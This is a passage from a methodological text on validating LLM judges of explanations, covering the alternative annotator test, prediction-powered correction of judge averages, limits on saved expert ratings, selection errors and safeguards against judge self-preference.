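2. For each item, measure how close that expert's rating is to the remaining experts' ratings, and how close the judge's rating is to them. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who chose the same label. For scores, it is the root mean square difference, where smaller is closer.
3. Calculate J, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and E, the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
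4. Use a paired t-test to check whether J is significantly greater than E − ε. The margin ε allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three doctors give an explanation scores of 2, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4.

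| Doctor set aside | Remaining scores | Doctor's distance | Judge's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Judge |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Judge |

Because of the margin, a judge can win a comparison even when the doctor is slightly ahead. Suppose that over 100 explanations the judge is closer than one doctor on 25, the doctor is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then J is 0.70 and E is 0.75. The difference of 0.05 is two standard errors below the margin of 0.2, so the judge wins (p = 0.02 before the correction). With enough items, a judge could win even if it were closer on only 20 in every 100 and further away on 39. A pass means that the judge is not much worse than an expert by this measure, not that it is as good.

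Unlike a correlation, the test measures the judge and the expert against the same target, which avoids the mismatched comparisons with the human ceiling described earlier. It also penalises a judge that ranks explanations correctly but scores them all two points too low.

A judge can give explanations scores close to the experts' scores, however, and still rank them poorly. On the SummEval summaries, a small Mistral model had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts, yet it was at least as close to the group as a randomly chosen expert 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but was as close only 48 per cent of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of ratings. The experts' averages for consistency and fluency were about 4.7 out of 5, so a judge that gives nearly everything a high score will usually be close. Researchers who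 want to compare explainers should report a correlation as well as a measure of closeness.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of which contained explanations of an AI system's output. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on SummEval or on a set of expert comparisons between chatbots. With four examples, two models passed on SummEval. On images of skin lesions, every model passed when rating colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A pass therefore applies to one model, one prompt and one quality, and a researcher who changes any of these should repeat the test. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

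The test can't detect a mistake that all the experts share. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge predicts the experts' majority label or average score. If three radiologists all wrongly accept "portable" as a sign of pneumonia, a judge that makes the same mistake gets a perfect result, and would lose to each of them if it rejected "portable" instead.

The test can also be too easy to pass when the experts barely agree. Calderon and colleagues expect inconsistent raters to make a pass less likely, but for yes-or-no labels the margin can make it more likely. Suppose three experts and a judge all answer by tossing a coin. When one expert is set aside, the judge will, on average, match the other two better than that expert does on an eighth of the items, worse on an eighth, and equally well on the rest. With 100 items and a margin of 0.2, the expected difference of zero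 is four standard errors below the margin, so the judge will almost certainly pass. Researchers should first check that the experts agree with one another more than they would by chance.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people rated different items. The researcher repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether agreement in this mixed panel is at most slightly lower than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-data experiments. As in Brassard and colleagues' replacement test, the mixed panel still contains pairs of humans, whose agreement with each other partly masks the model's lower agreement with them.

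### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails such a test can still be useful, because a researcher can measure its average error and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the predictive model. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) separately reached the same conclusion, but found that an earlier correction method was valid only under very strong assumptions.

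For a proxy judge, the formula is:

corrected average = judge's average on all explanations + (experts' average − judge's average on the explanations that both scored)

Suppose an LLM judge gives 1,000 explanations an average score of 4.1. Experts score 100 of them and average 3.5, while the judge averages 4.0 on the same 100. The judge scores these 0.5 points too high, so the corrected average is 4.1 + (3.5 − 4.0) = 3.6. The 100 explanations must be a random sample. If the experts scored only short explanations and the judge overrated long ones more, the correction would be too small.

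The correction removes a judge's self-preference only if researchers calculate it separately for each explainer. Suppose experts would give two explainers the same average score of 3.5, but the judge gives 4.5 to the one built on the same model as the judge and 4.0 to the other. A single correction calculated from equal numbers of explanations by each would subtract 0.75 from both scores, giving 3.75 and 3.25, so the half-point advantage would remain. Separate corrections of 1.0 and 0.5 would give 3.5 for both.

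The correction works even if researchers don't know why the judge favours an explainer. It removes the average effect of self-preference, of a shortcut the judge shares with the explained model, or of tuning to a model's answers, as long as the experts' scores don't have the same bias. If the experts make the same mistake as the judge, or saw the judge's scores before giving their own, the error remains.

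*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative for yes-or-no verdicts. It builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate and allows those rates to vary between kinds of output.

### How many expert ratings a judge can save

Applying the full correction can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge's scores are only loosely related to the experts', the difference between the two averages on 100 explanations is itself very noisy. Researchers can reduce the judge's influence with a weight λ:

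weighted estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all explanations − judge's average on the shared ones)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' average alone. The best λ is the covariance between the experts' and judge's scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. If both sets of scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.7, λ is 0.7 and the estimate in the example is 3.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 3.57. With equal spreads, the full correction is less precise than the experts' average alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

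The Pearson correlation r between the judge's and the experts' scores sets the largest possible saving in expert ratings. The judge's scores account for a share r² of the variance in the experts' scores. With unlimited judge scores, only the remaining 1 − r² of the variance contributes sampling error to the estimated average. The estimate is then as precise as one from 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert ratings alone.

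| r | Largest gain in effective expert sample | 100 expert ratings are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 526 |

With 1,000 judge scores instead of an unlimited number, 100 expert ratings at r = 0.7 are as informative as about 179 expert ratings alone. A correlation of 0.7, which many papers would report as strong, therefore reduces the number of expert ratings needed by slightly less than half.

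The number of expert ratings a judge can save depends on its correlation with the expert within a single explainer's output. In the earlier example of a good and a poor explainer, the judge's scores were unrelated to the expert's within each explainer, but the pooled Pearson correlation was 0.88. Someone relying on the pooled correlation would expect to need less than a quarter as many expert ratings, but the judge would save none when estimating either explainer's average.

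Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a related limit for yes-or-no verdicts. Let a be the share of verdicts on which the judge agrees with the trusted standard, and b the share of the system's outputs that are correct by that standard. If a is at least 0.5 and no greater than b, then r² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the effective sample size. In their setting, a is no greater than b when the judge is no better at its task than the system it evaluates is at its own.

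Suppose experts would accept 90 of every 100 explanations from a good explainer, and the judge agrees with them on 90. If all ten of its errors are rejections of acceptable explanations, r² is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8. If five are wrong rejections and five are wrong approvals, r² is 0.20 and the gain is 1.25. A judge that approved everything would also agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time but would save nothing. For a poorer explainer, with 60 acceptable explanations in 100, a judge that made five errors of each kind would give a gain of 2.7. The gain is therefore smallest for the best explainers, which are usually the ones researchers most want to compare.

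The limit applies to methods that give an unbiased estimate and choose the items for expert rating uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues proved it for every such method when the judge's verdicts are also yes or no, but only for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives graded scores. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated system could give up to a fourfold gain, so the limit is looser where checking an output is much easier than producing it. Checking may have been much easier for GPT-6 Luna when it judged advice to people refused a benefit, because it had the complete rules.

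Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU and on expert comparisons of chatbots. The gain in effective sample size stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With graded scores on MMLU, it also slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat less accurate Llama 3 70B. Earlier studies of the same correction rarely found gains above 50 per cent. Stratified sampling, which samples separately from different groups of items, can help somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues found that the effective sample still rarely more than doubled for the strongest systems.

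### Using a judge to pick the best explanations

A judge that estimates averages well can still be bad at choosing the best explanation or explainer, which is often what researchers want to do. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) compared GPT-4o's scores for the 1,600 SummEval summaries with human ratings of four qualities. The median Spearman correlation was 0.285. Only 15 per cent of the summaries in GPT-4o's top tenth were also in the human top tenth, against 10 per cent expected from random selection.

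On a five-point scale, people rated GPT-4o's top tenth of summaries an average of 0.17 points above the mean for all summaries. Their own top tenth averaged 0.85 points above the mean, so selecting with GPT-4o captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Selecting with a single human rater's scores instead increased the overlap with the people's top tenth by about 26 percentage points.

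The choice of raters may partly explain this poor result. Narayanan found that another model's scores hardly correlated with those of SummEval's crowdworkers, whereas Calderon and colleagues' figure of 0.54 for GPT-4o covered only the three experts. Selection would probably have worked better against the experts' ratings.

Even when the judge's scores correlate well with the experts' scores, the judge and the experts can differ widely on which explanations are best. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.7, only about 47 per cent of the judge's top tenth will be in the experts' top tenth. An explanation can get a very high score because it is very good or because the judge overrated it, and choosing the highest scores selects for both. The more explanations a researcher chooses from, the more error is likely to inflate the highest score.

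The judge may also be worse at judging the best explanations than the rest. As with the search systems at TREC, much of its correlation with experts can come from recognising the worst items. Among fluent, well-organised explanations, the remaining differences may be in accuracy, which the judge can't check. GPT-4o's scores fit this pattern. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.285 would give an overlap of a little over 20 per cent, but the observed overlap was 15 per cent. On two of the four qualities, people also gave below-average ratings to the summaries with GPT-4o's highest score, though this is weaker evidence because few summaries appear to have shared that score.

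Choi and colleagues propose forecasting how much quality will improve as selection becomes stricter:

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from choosing at random, A is proportional to the covariance between the judge's scores and human ratings, and B corrects for how quality changes towards the top. If B is negative, the gain flattens out as selection becomes stricter. For GPT-4o at d = 0.10, where the actual gain averaged 0.068 points, including B reduced the forecast's average error from 0.017 to 0.012 points. At d = 0.20, the error was still only about 0.017 points, with an average gain of 0.090. The formula describes a gradual shift towards high-scoring items, so the forecast is useful for slightly favouring high-scoring explanations but not for picking a single winner. Picking the best of eight gives a d of about 1.2, far beyond these values.

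Choosing between explainers has a similar problem. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the trusted standard on 90 per cent of verdicts for every system, it is certain to order two systems correctly only when they differ by more than 20 percentage points, because it could overrate one by ten points and underrate the other by ten. They also prove that a judge can completely reverse the correct order of classifiers that choose between two labels, if the classifiers are right wherever the judge is right. Any additional correct answer is then on an item the judge gets wrong, so it counts as a disagreement, and the best classifier gets the lowest score. This is a formal version of Soboroff's objection that no system can measurably outperform the reference.

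In a safer design, the judge produces a generous shortlist and experts make the final choice. Experts should also rate a random sample of the explanations the judge rejected, to check whether it discarded the best ones. If the researchers use one set of expert ratings to choose the winner, they need a second set to estimate how good it is. The winner's ratings in the first set will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the judge's scores do.

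### Which safeguard works against which problem

Researchers also try to reduce circularity by changing the judge or the information it receives. Each common safeguard addresses some of the four routes to circularity but does little about the others.

| Safeguard | Judge favours its own model's writing | Judge shares the explained model's shortcut | Developers tuned the explainer to a model's answers | Experts saw a model's answer |
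|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Usually helps | Helps if the shortcut is not widespread | Helps if the two models' answers differ | No effect |
| Panel of several families | Dilutes it | Helps if the shortcut is not widespread | Dilutes it | No effect |
| Hidden authorship | Helps slightly | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Broken explanations | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Rarely reveals it | No effect |
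| Experts rate first, without the judge's scores | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

Changing the model family is the simplest safeguard, and it also helps researchers find the source of an error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one model family for every agent and judge, and acknowledges that it can't separate the faults of language model judges in general from those of that family. It also notes that other studies report errors in the same direction across families, which changing the family would not remove.

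The source of a text can affect its rating even when a different model judges it. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues had models from several families, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two kinds of medical model, assess answers to French medical questions, and found that the judgements varied depending on which source had written the answer. Researchers who validate a judge on one explainer's output should therefore check it again on another's.

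*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that medical studies that combine LLM judgements may take them from different models, repeated runs of one model, or different prompts. Repeated runs average out random variation but keep every systematic preference, and different prompts probably keep most of them. Different models help to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.6, averaging five judges reduces the error variance only to 68 per cent of one judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 60 per cent. Calderon and colleagues' ensembles of GPT and Gemini models did no better than single models given four examples in the prompt.

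Panels work better against self-preference if researchers exclude any judge from the same model family as the model that wrote the explanation. Explanations from different models then get slightly different panels, so the researchers have to adjust for how strict each judge is.

Hiding authorship removes the effect of names and labels, but Ansari and colleagues' medical judges favoured their own answers even without names. For explanations, researchers should also hide the name of the method, since in XAI-Arena GPT-5.4 may have rated SHAP on its reputation. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) combines hidden authorship with a panel of models and with experts. Specialists and three leading models compared the same pairs of clinical answers on the same five qualities, with authorship hidden and the order randomised. A researcher can therefore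 check whether any model prefers its own answers more than the specialists do.

Keeping the experts' ratings independent takes little effort, but researchers have to plan for it and report it. They should collect the experts' scores before the experts see the LLM judge's, and state how many of the reference scores came from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, experts scored 15 of the 54 collections of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Agreement with the full set is therefore mostly agreement with a model, as is stated openly in the paper.

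Deliberately broken explanations test the judge without much expert time, because the researcher knows what is wrong with them. The researcher can swap in the explanation of a different case, reverse the main claim, or replace the feature that mattered most with one that had no effect. A judge that scores the broken version as highly as the original isn't assessing the content. *Ranking Over Scoring* (De la Iglesia, Goenaga and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of control in its evaluation of medical arguments written by language models. It ranks the arguments using related tasks instead of asking a judge to score them, and its evaluators remained reliable when some of the texts contained no argument.

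To test for self-preference, researchers can take explanations written by the judge's own model and by other models, and break them all in the same way. If the judge accepts more of its own model's broken explanations, quality can't be the reason. To test for shared shortcuts, they can train a classifier to rely on a known irrelevant word, as in the "7 / 10" experiments on film reviews, and check whether the judge accepts that word as a good reason. This second test only covers shortcuts the researchers have thought of.

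The faults should leave the text as fluent as before, since a judge can reject garbled sentences without understanding the case. They should also be about as subtle as those the judge will meet in practice. Explanations like GPT-3.5's sensible-sounding reasons for choosing a nurse are a harder and more useful control than text with no argument. The number of controls also matters, because a judge that rejects all 50 broken explanations could still accept up to about 6 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence.
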